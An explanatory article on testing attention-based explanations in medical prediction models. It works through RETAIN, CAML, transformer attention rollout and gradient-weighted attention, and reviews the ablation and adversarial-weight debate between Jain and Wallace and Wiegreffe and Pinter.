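# Testing attention-based explanations in medical prediction models: ablation, model comparison, clinician review and the limits of single-patient examples

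## What does it mean to validate an attention-based explanation?

An attention-based explanation presents the items in a patient's record that have the largest attention weights as the reasons for a medical model's prediction. If a model puts a woman's chance of a heart failure admission at 42%, for example, the screen may show that figure beside her record and shade a diuretic prescription dark red. Validating the explanation means finding out whether the prescription deserves the shading. The answer depends on what a reader takes the shading to mean. It has at least four possible meanings, and each needs its own kind of test.

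### What the models take in and put out

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests, measurements and notes. Some of it is codes and numbers, and some is free text that doctors and nurses write. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* lists irregular timing, noise and missing values among the difficulties of working with these records. Staff also decide which blood tests to order and when, so the record reflects their behaviour as well as the patient's body.

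A prediction model takes in a patient's record up to some moment and outputs a probability. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes risk prediction, which concerns a future illness or event, from diagnosis, where the disease is usually already present. Hospitals use such models routinely. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai, 2026) describes one that has run inside the record system of Singapore General Hospital since 2023. It estimates a surgical patient's risk of dying within 30 days and of needing more than 24 hours in intensive care.

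Comet is a much larger family of models from Epic Systems (a maker of hospital record software), Microsoft Research and Yale. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained it on the records of 118 million patients. The model takes one patient's history as a time-ordered sequence of diagnoses, drug orders, test results and other events, then generates many possible continuations, one event at a time. The share of continuations that contain a stroke, for example, can serve as the estimated probability of a stroke.

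Developers usually report how well a model ranks patients, commonly using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients who had the outcome received estimates of 0.40 and 0.15, and three who did not received 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair a patient who had the outcome with one who did not. The model orders every pair correctly except 0.15 and 0.20, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that can't tell the groups apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

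Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the AUROC stays the same if every estimate is divided by 100, although a woman at very high risk of cancer would then seem to need no major surgery. The AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities match the observed rates (calibration), whether the model leads to better decisions, or what the model bases its predictions on. Because it depends only on the order of the outputs, two models can have the same AUROC while one relies on blood tests and the other on billing codes.

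### Attention as a weighted sum

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, developed attention for translating sentences. For each word of the translation, their model scores every position in the source sentence, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent those positions, each multiplied by its weight. In an EHR model the positions may be hospital visits or single diagnosis codes. If item i has score eᵢ and vector hᵢ, the arithmetic is:

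αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)]

c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

The top line is the softmax function. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The rest of the model takes the result, c, as input. The example below has three visits, and each vector is a single number for simplicity.

| Item | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
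|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March visit | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| June visit | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| September visit | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 0.71 |

A display of the weights would shade March darkest, since it has two thirds of the total weight, but June supplies most of the sum. If someone deletes the March visit, the softmax divides the whole weight between June (0.731) and September (0.269), and the sum rises from 0.71 to 1.73. If a higher sum means a higher risk, the March visit was lowering the predicted risk. Its weight cannot show this because softmax weights are never negative.

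The vectors that attention weighs usually already combine information from several parts of the input. In the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, for example, each vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around one position. In a medical model, a large weight on the June visit may therefore reflect information from March. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem for RETAIN, the best-known medical model of this kind, noting that its weights apply to intermediate representations and only indirectly to the entries in the record.

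A model can also produce many attention weights for one input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that Comet uses, which is built almost entirely out of attention. Its formula for attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. Each score is the dot product of a "query" vector from Q and a "key" vector from K, divided by the square root of the vectors' length dₖ, and V holds the values to add up. The original model ran eight of these calculations in parallel in each of the six layers that process its input. That gives 48 sets of weights for one input, so anyone who wants a single number per item has to choose how to combine them.

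Researchers have read attention weights as reasons for a model's output since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues described a weight as reflecting the importance of its item, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Jin and colleagues caution against applying this reading directly to medicine.

### Four claims behind one highlighted feature

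In an invented example, a 66-year-old woman is about to leave hospital. A model estimates a 42% chance that she will be readmitted for heart failure within a year, and the screen highlights four entries in her record. The ward doctor might conclude from any one of these entries that the model used it (faithfulness), that it makes clinical sense (plausibility), that seeing it helps him (usefulness), or that it points to a cause of her illness (causation).

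*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies fairly easily to models that use medical records.

| Highlighted entry | Did the model use it? | Does it make sense to the doctor? | Does it help him? | Does it cause heart failure? |
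|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide, a diuretic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blood test at 3 a.m. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| High blood pressure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doxorubicin, 12 years ago | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Deleting the furosemide entry lowers the estimated risk of admission from 42% to 25%, so the model used the entry. The doctor finds the highlight sensible because patients with heart failure take the drug to remove excess fluid. But he prescribed it himself that morning, so he learns nothing from the highlight. The drug also doesn't cause heart failure, and someone who took the highlight to mean that it does and stopped the prescription could cause the admission that the model predicted.

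The doctor is puzzled to see the hour of a blood test highlighted, because cardiology textbooks don't mention it. Then he realises that the night staff ordered the test because they were worried, and that the score partly reflects their worry. The highlight seemed implausible, but it led him to stop treating the score as independent evidence.

High blood pressure causes heart failure, so the highlight looks right to the doctor. It prompts him to check her treatment, which turns out to be too weak. But deleting the diagnosis leaves the model's estimate at 42%. The diagnosis had a large attention weight but no effect on the output, so the explanation was wrong about the model even though it helped the patient.

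Doxorubicin, a cancer drug, can damage the heart muscle, sometimes years after treatment. It did so in this patient, and the model used the entry. The ward doctor doesn't know of the link, assumes the highlight is an error and ignores it. A cardiologist would probably have judged it differently, so a plausibility result should always include a description of the reviewers.

Because one of these claims can be true when another is false, each needs its own evidence. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the input or the model's internal weights and observe the output. They cannot rely on clinicians' opinions, because people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". The usual test is to erase the items that the explanation ranks highest, which should change the prediction, or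 the items it ranks lowest, which should not. Two widely used scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measure these effects.

Erasure relies on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Independence is doubtful in medical records, where the meaning of a kidney test result can depend on whether the patient takes a diuretic.

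They also argue that the claim that attention is interpretable by design has to be tested like any other, even though the weights are part of the model's own calculation. They advise against simply classing explanations as faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more practical to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input.

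Clinicians' judgement is the right way to test whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the model made its prediction. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) describes how an explanation can have either property without the other. An enormous list of numbers may describe a model accurately but be impossible for a person to follow, while a short, fluent summary may convince a doctor but have no connection with the model's calculation. The summary seems more dangerous on a ward, because nothing about it would make a doctor suspicious.

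Testing whether highlights are useful requires comparing what clinicians do with and without them. Better decisions would not prove that the highlights were accurate, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a thought experiment. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

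Experiments on a model cannot establish causation in patients. That takes a clinical trial, or an observational study designed to separate causes from correlates. Models learn to predict, and the treatment of a disease can predict it as well as its cause can. The field's language sometimes obscures this distinction. Mesinovic and colleagues quote the view that a more interpretable system makes it easier to identify "cause-and-effect relationships within the system's inputs and outputs". The phrase refers to what changes the model's output, which is a matter of faithfulness, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about disease.

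### One prediction and the model as a whole

The table covers only one woman. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across patients. Wood-Doughty and colleagues observe that medical experts want both. Most methods provide only local explanations, according to Jin and colleagues, although some researchers try to combine many of them into a general pattern.

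Deleting an entry may affect one patient's estimate much more than it affects the average patient's. Deleting furosemide lowers this woman's estimate by 17 percentage points. Over ten thousand patients the average fall might be a single point, perhaps because many of them take the drug for swelling from liver disease and the model relies on other entries in their records. Averages can also mislead. If an entry raises the estimate by ten points in half the patients and lowers it by ten in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the model depends on it in every case.

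### Two meanings of ablation

Researchers use the word "ablation" for two experiments, and papers on medical models often contain only one of them. In feature ablation, the experimenter leaves the model unchanged, removes or replaces something in the patient's record, such as the furosemide entry, and measures the change in the prediction. The result is evidence about faithfulness for one patient or, with enough repetitions, for many.

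In component ablation, researchers remove part of a model, such as its attention layer, usually retrain the rest from scratch, and measure the change in accuracy. If the AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.81, the layer helped the model rank patients. That doesn't show whether the entries with the largest weights were the ones that moved a particular patient's estimate, because a layer can improve accuracy by mixing information in ways that its weights do not reveal. If the AUROC stays at 0.84, a model without attention can do equally well, but the original model may still have relied heavily on the entries it highlighted.

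## How does a medical model produce highlighted features?

A highlight starts as a number that software assigns to an entry in the patient's record. This number is sometimes a plain attention weight, but it often comes from a longer calculation that combines the weight with the values it multiplies or with weights from other layers. Each of these calculations leaves out part of the model's computation.

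Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN to make its predictions explainable while keeping the accuracy of a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary from each item to the next. By the last visit, the summary contains something from every earlier one, so it is hard to trace a prediction back to a particular entry. In the usual attention model of the time, a recurrent network produced the vectors and a simpler network produced the weights. RETAIN instead uses recurrence to produce the weights and a simpler network to produce the vectors.

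### RETAIN step by step

**Embedding.** The input for visit j is a list xⱼ of zeros and ones, with a one for every code that staff recorded. The model multiplies it by a matrix E:

vⱼ = E xⱼ

Each code has its own column in E, and the visit's vector vⱼ is the sum of the columns for its codes, so it contains nothing from any other visit.

**Visit weights.** A recurrent network runs through the vectors backwards, from the latest visit to the earliest, and produces a vector gⱼ for each. A linear step turns gⱼ into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

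eⱼ = w_α·gⱼ + b_α

α₁, …, αₙ = softmax(e₁, …, eₙ)

**Variable weights.** A second recurrent network, also running backwards, produces a vector hⱼ for each visit, and from it a list of weights:

βⱼ = tanh(W_β hⱼ + b_β)

βⱼ contains one weight for each coordinate of vⱼ. The tanh function keeps each weight between −1 and 1, so it can shrink a coordinate or reverse its sign. The coordinates do not correspond to individual codes, so βⱼ does not directly give the weight on a drug.

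**Context vector.** The model multiplies each visit's vector by both sets of weights and adds up the results (⊙ means coordinate by coordinate):

c = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + … + αₙ(βₙ ⊙ vₙ)

**Prediction.** A last linear step gives a number called the logit, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w·c + b)

Choi and colleagues run the networks backwards to imitate a doctor who starts with the most recent visit, and to let the weights on old visits change as new ones arrive. If the networks ran forwards, the first visit would get the same score for every later prediction, whatever had happened since.

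RETAIN was tested on predicting heart failure, using records from the American health system Sutter Health. The data covered 3,884 patients who developed the disease and 28,903 similar patients who did not, with codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis. RETAIN's AUROC was 0.871, the same as an ordinary recurrent network's, while logistic regression on simple counts of codes reached 0.790. A version with visit weights but no variable weights scored 0.872, so the variable weights seem to have added nothing to accuracy on this task. Their purpose was to make the explanation more detailed. On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at the next visit, RETAIN's ten highest-ranked guesses included 67.7% of the diagnoses, slightly below the recurrent network's 69.1%.

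RETAIN is still in use. *RASPER* (2026) predicts outcomes from patients' codes and summaries of their notes, using RETAIN for the codes.

### The contribution formula

The visit weight α shows which visit had a large share of the sum, but it doesn't distinguish a heart valve diagnosis from a flu vaccination on the same day. Choi and colleagues therefore did more than display α.

Since vⱼ is a sum of columns of E, it can go into the equation for the context vector in that form. Writing Eₖ for the column that belongs to code k, and xⱼₖ for the entry that records whether visit j contains it, the logit becomes:

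logit = b + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ [w·(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] xⱼₖ

Every term in the double sum belongs to one code at one visit. That term is the code's contribution:

ω(j, k) = αⱼ [w·(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] xⱼₖ

The contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the logit. Contributions can be negative, so unlike softmax weights alone, they can show that a code lowers the estimate. Later tools reused the formula. For example, *RetainVis* (2018), an interactive display built on an extended version of RETAIN, scores each visit by adding up the contributions of all its codes.

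Choi and colleagues use the formula to find the input that changes the probability most while "keeping α and β values fixed as the attention of doctors". But neither is fixed when the model runs. The softmax makes αⱼ depend on every visit, and because the second network runs backwards, βⱼ depends on visit j and all the visits after it. Deleting a code can therefore change the weights on the other codes.

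Suppose a record has code A at one visit and code B at another. A has a value of 1 and B a value of 2, where "value" means everything in the formula except α. The visit weights are 0.2 for A's visit and 0.8 for B's, and b is zero.

| | From A | From B | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| B deleted, weights held fixed | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
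| B deleted, weights recalculated | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

By the formula, B contributes 1.6 to the logit. But when the model runs again without B, the weight on A rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the other 0.3 stays on a visit that is now empty and adds nothing, so the logit falls by only 1.1. A doctor who relied on the formula would expect the risk to drop by 31 percentage points without code B, but it would drop by only 19.

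A feature's contribution can even have the wrong sign. If B's value were 0.5, its contribution would be +0.4 and the full logit would be 0.6. Deleting B would still move A's weight to 0.7, and the logit would rise to 0.7. B would therefore appear to be a reason for the high estimate, although removing it makes the estimate higher.

Deletion is not always more accurate than the formula. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same shifting of weight in language models. In its example, two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1. Removing either position's score shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed. In a medical record, the two positions might be the same diagnosis entered at two visits. Contributions of 0.5 each seem a fair description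 of that case, while deleting one entry at a time would suggest that the diagnosis didn't matter.

Some information never receives a contribution. The order of the visits affects RETAIN's prediction only through the weights α and β, because the model sums the visits and a sum is the same in any order. Choi and colleagues found that adding the time since the first visit raised the AUROC by 0.003, but they fed it only into the networks that calculate these weights, so it receives no contribution either. A long gap between visits could therefore change a patient's estimate without being highlighted.

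The contributions thus break down one sum exactly. How well they predict the effect of changing the record depends on how much the attention weights change in response, which will vary between patients and between trained models. Choi and colleagues did not measure this, and illustrated the formula with one patient's record.

### Highlighting phrases in clinical notes

The evidence for a diagnosis may be a handful of words in a discharge summary of more than a thousand. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML, a model designed to find such phrases while assigning billing codes to summaries of intensive care stays. This task is easier than forecasting in one respect, since the summary describes what has already happened, but there are 8,922 possible codes and a typical stay has about 16.

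CAML first turns each word into a vector. A convolution, which applies the same small calculation to every run of k neighbouring words, then produces a vector hₙ for each position n in the text:

hₙ = g(W_c ∗ xₙ…ₙ₊ₖ₋₁ + b_c)

Here g is a non-linear function, and W_c and b_c are numbers that the model learns. An ordinary convolutional network would now condense all the positions into one vector for the whole document. CAML makes a separate vector for every code ℓ. Each code has its own learned vector u_ℓ, and the match between u_ℓ and a position determines the position's weight:

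α_ℓ = softmax(Hᵀu_ℓ)

v_ℓ = Σₙ α_ℓ,ₙ hₙ

p_ℓ = σ(w_ℓ·v_ℓ + b_ℓ)

CAML calculates separate attention weights for each medical code, so the phrase "ejection fraction of 20%" can have a large weight for heart failure and almost none for a broken hip. It was also more accurate than a convolutional network without attention. On average, 71% of the eight codes that CAML ranked highest for a stay were correct, compared with 58% for the other network.

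To explain a code, Mullenbach and colleagues take the position with the largest weight and display four words from there, with five words of context on either side. (A physician rated these snippets.) The weight is only half of the calculation, however. Substituting v_ℓ into the last equation gives:

logit_ℓ = b_ℓ + Σₙ α_ℓ,ₙ (w_ℓ·hₙ)

The term in brackets determines whether a phrase counts for or against the code, but the method ignores this term when choosing the snippet. "No evidence of pneumonia" could therefore get the largest weight for pneumonia while pushing the predicted probability of pneumonia towards zero. Someone who saw only the highlighted words might well work that out, but a less obvious phrase would make the problem harder to spot. Multiplying the weight by the term in brackets, as RETAIN's formula does, would be easy, although the result would again hold the weights fixed.

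The model also produces a top snippet for each of the 8,922 codes, including the thousands that don't apply to the patient, because the weights for a code must add up to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to it. A highlight therefore means little without the predicted probability for its code.

### What changes in a transformer

RETAIN applies its visit weights, and CAML its phrase weights, once, just before the prediction. A transformer calculates attention in every layer, with several versions of the calculation, called heads, running in parallel. In 2021 Jin and colleagues described transformers as relatively rare outside text, but transformers have since become a standard design for coded records.

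Early transformer models of medical records were published with attention displays. *BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) trained a transformer on the records of nearly 1.6 million people and presented the model's attention as a personalised view of how a patient's diseases develop. *Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) used the diagnosis codes of 28 million patients. Its model has six layers with six heads each and accepts up to 512 codes. Each head has a weight for every pair of positions, so a full-length record produces about 9.4 million attention weights.

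Attention patterns differ between layers, so the features a display highlights depend on which layer's weights it uses. Rasmy and colleagues found that heads in the first two layers mostly linked codes within a visit, or the same code across visits. Some medically meaningful links appeared in the middle layers. The patterns in the last two layers were diffuse and hard to interpret.

One common choice is to display the attention weights from the last layer. Many transformers add an artificial item, called a summary token, to the record and make the prediction from its final vector. The displayed weights connect this token to the other positions and are usually averaged over the heads. They are easy to extract, but not every model has them. Med-BERT, for example, averages the outputs from all the visits instead of using a summary token, because Rasmy and colleagues expected a single token to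 lose too much of a long record.

The larger difficulty is that by the last layer each position contains information from more than one entry. Suppose a record contains a kidney test and a diuretic. In the first layer, the kidney test's position gives 80% of its attention to the diuretic. In the second and last layer, the summary token gives a weight of 0.8 to the kidney test's position and 0.2 to the diuretic's. A display of last-layer attention would shade the kidney test four times as heavily as the diuretic, although much of the information at the kidney test's position came from the diuretic.

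### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so each position keeps some of what it already had. Attention rollout represents this by averaging the layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which links each position only to itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

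Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

In the example, half of the summary token's final vector comes from the token itself, 0.4 from the kidney test's position and 0.1 from the diuretic's. But by then the kidney test's position is 60% kidney test and 40% diuretic. If the diuretic's position takes nothing from other positions, the kidney test's share is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the diuretic's is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.26, so the diuretic now ranks above the kidney test.

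Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the summary token's attention in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout had little advantage in a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences. Its correlation with the output's sensitivity to each word was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for last-layer attention.

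Rollout uses the attention weights but ignores the value vectors they multiply. A position with a large weight therefore receives a high score even if its value vector is close to zero or it lowers the estimate. The method also assumes that information combines linearly from layer to layer, although each layer contains non-linear steps, and its even split between old and new information is a convention. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution because of such simplifications. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI, describes rollout as having no theoretical justification.

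In transformers that generate a record event by event, as Comet does, each position can normally attend only to earlier events. Every later position can attend to the first events in the record, and these events collect more attention for that reason alone. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using rollout. Without this correction, a childhood vaccination might look important mainly because it came first.

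### Gradient-weighted attention

A gradient measures how much an output would change if a number inside the model rose slightly. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) used gradients to bring the prediction into the calculation. They multiply each attention weight's gradient by a relevance score. To get that score, they work back layer by layer from the prediction to the record, dividing the output among each layer's inputs. Unlike rollout, this method accounts for the value vectors and the layers that contain no attention.

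A simpler version followed. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance score with the attention weight. For an outcome with score y, the calculation in each layer is:

Ā = average over heads of (∂y/∂A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

A is a head's attention matrix, and the plus sign means negative numbers become zero. R starts as the identity matrix and accumulates each layer's result, from first to last. The summary token's row of R then contains one score per entry.

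Suppose in one head the kidney test has a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of −0.5, while the diuretic has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 2. The products are −0.4 and 0.4. The method sets the negative product to zero and keeps the positive one, so this head adds to the diuretic's score but not to the kidney test's. Multiplying by the gradient also reduces the influence of heads that hardly affect the outcome. Chefer and colleagues argue that a plain average over heads distorts the scores because some heads matter much more than others.

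If the negative products are dropped, a drug that lowers a patient's estimated risk gets no highlight, even though a doctor may want to see it. Running the calculation again for the opposite outcome should recover at least some of these entries, but a display that shows only the risk would omit them.

The gradient is also calculated as if one weight could rise while the others stayed the same, because it is taken with respect to the weight after the softmax. Edin and colleagues prove that when several heavily weighted positions carry similar information, the output can be very sensitive to a position's weight but almost insensitive to the score from which the softmax calculates that weight. Raising one position's score takes weight away from the similar positions, and the two effects cancel.

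Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, applied gradient-weighted attention to hospital records, where it did well in removal tests. They also added an attention layer to StageNet, a recurrent model, which let them use the method there too.

### Highlights for one outcome or for all

A hospital might use one transformer to estimate both a patient's risk of dying and her risk of readmission. Last-layer attention and rollout would produce the same highlights for both, because neither calculation depends on which outcome is being predicted. For a model with a single yes-or-no prediction, they would highlight the same entries as reasons for "yes" and for "no". Training a separate model for each outcome partly solves this problem, because the models will have different weights.

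| Number on display | What it leaves out | Specific to one outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN's visit weight | Differences between codes in a visit; whether they raise or lower the risk | No |
| RETAIN's contribution | Changes in the weights when the record changes | Yes |
| CAML's phrase weight | Whether the phrase counts for or against the code | Yes |
| Last-layer attention | Earlier layers; value vectors; direction of the effect | No |
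| Attention rollout | Value vectors; non-linear steps; direction of the effect | No |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Entries that lower the score; shifts of weight between entries | Yes |

When researchers compare methods, it matters whether the highlights are specific to one diagnosis. To remove this specificity, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based highlights over the three diagnoses in their breast MRI task. Gradient-weighted rollout then lost most of its advantage over plain rollout in the removal test. Much of what the gradient contributes may be information about which outcome to explain.

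Some recent developers do not use attention to explain their models, even when the models consist largely of it. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du (2026) describes a transformer trained on the records of 75 million patients and explained with Integrated Gradients. This method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real record and adds up the gradients along the way. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a second transformer to imitate the predictions of a first one, on records that averaged about 2,400 events. They then scored the events with SHAP, which estimates each event's average effect when it is added to different combinations of the others. Because SHAP explains the imitation here, its scores apply to the original model only as far as the two models reach their predictions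 in the same way.

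## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

If attention weights explain a prediction, changing them should usually change the prediction. Researchers can test this without altering the patient's record. They let the model calculate its weights as usual, replace them with different ones, and run the rest of the calculation.

The table shows this for the three hospital visits in the earlier example, whose values were 0.2 for March, 2.0 for June and 1.0 for September.

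| What the experimenter does | March | June | September | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the weights alone | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.71 |
| Shuffles them | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.47 |
| Searches for very different weights with the same sum | 0.359 | 0 | 0.641 | 0.71 |
| Sets the largest to zero and rescales the rest | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.73 |

Two of the changes at least double the sum. The search leaves it at 0.71, although June now has no weight and September has the most. A doctor who saw these weights would get a different explanation of the same prediction. Such alternatives are easy to find because several weights can be adjusted and together they only have to reproduce one number. This example has three weights, and a discharge summary may have two thousand.

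The effect of changing the weights also depends on the values being weighted. If the values were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the weighted sum would stay between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the weights. Similarly, a recurrent network can spread information along the sequence until every position carries much the same content, and changing the weights then has little effect.

### "Attention is not explanation"

The shuffling and searching tests come from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mainly tested recurrent networks on film reviews, news articles and other texts. Two of the tasks were clinical and used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. One was to predict whether a summary had the billing code for diabetes, and the other was to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

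Before altering any attention weights, Jain and Wallace compared them with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when the word was left out. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.38 to 0.47 on the two clinical tasks. It was 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia in a much simpler model that processes each word separately before attention.

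They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For one scathing film review, which the model scored at 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive, the median change was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when a single word had most of the weight.

In a more demanding test, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction for each text by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. For a large share of texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the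 maximum.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model judged a patient diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes so reliably that the model cannot make the prediction without them. Very different weights did give the same answer when the model judged a patient not diabetic. This seems natural, since that prediction rests on the absence of certain words, which attention weights cannot highlight.

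Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found. They also accept that a prediction may have several valid explanations, though they think a model should then highlight all of them.

### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a less demanding claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that attention adds up. They did not examine how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the sum of the vectors would shrink towards zero in a way the model never encountered in training, which might itself affect the result.

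The models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, so none of the data were clinical. Serrano and Smith first removed the largest weight and compared the effect with that of removing a random one. Removing the largest nearly always had a greater effect. But in models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the classification for 84% to 90% of texts. For only 8% to 12%, removing the largest weight changed the classification and removing the random one did not. This is probably partly because texts repeat information. Several sentences of a question about sport, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic.

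To deal with repetition, they removed weights one after another until the classification changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often did better. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before attention), ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often worked slightly better still. Gradient-weighted attention uses the same product. In hospital data, Fan and colleagues found its attributions the most faithful of those they tested, and it took about a fifteenth of the computing time of Integrated Gradients.

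The encoder made a large difference. Models with recurrent encoders often kept their original answer until most of the attention weights were removed, while models that mixed only neighbouring words changed their answer sooner. When the encoder did no mixing, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. The problem therefore comes partly from the mixing that happens before attention, which is consistent with the higher correlations Jain and Wallace found in their simplest models.

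### The reply

Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the search for alternative weights in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A trained model calculates its attention weights with a layer that was trained together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that layer and chosen new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find their success surprising, because an average film review has 179 words whose weights can be adjusted and only one output to match. No one had shown that a single model could produce such weights consistently across texts. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

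They proposed four tests and ran them on several of the same datasets, including the two clinical ones. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

A version of the model trained to give every position the same weight was almost as accurate as the original on two news datasets, so the learned weights could explain little of the original's performance there. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia.

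Retraining the same model from different random starting values also changes its attention weights, so an alternative set is only remarkable if it differs by more than that. For patients without the diabetes code, retraining alone gave quite different weights, which makes the search results for those patients less remarkable. It is still a problem for a hospital, because retraining a model could change its highlights without changing its predictions.

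"Attention is not not Explanation" applied the trained recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. Arbitrary weights should not improve that model. On the diabetes task, the simpler model reached an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights.

**A trained adversary.** Finally, they trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different weights. For each text it minimised

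loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, and the second is the difference between their weights. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On diabetes, one adversary matched the original model's F1 of 0.775 with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41. Raising the divergence to 0.65 lowered F1 to 0.690. Consistent alternatives exist, as Jain and Wallace supposed, but they are less extreme than those their search produced.

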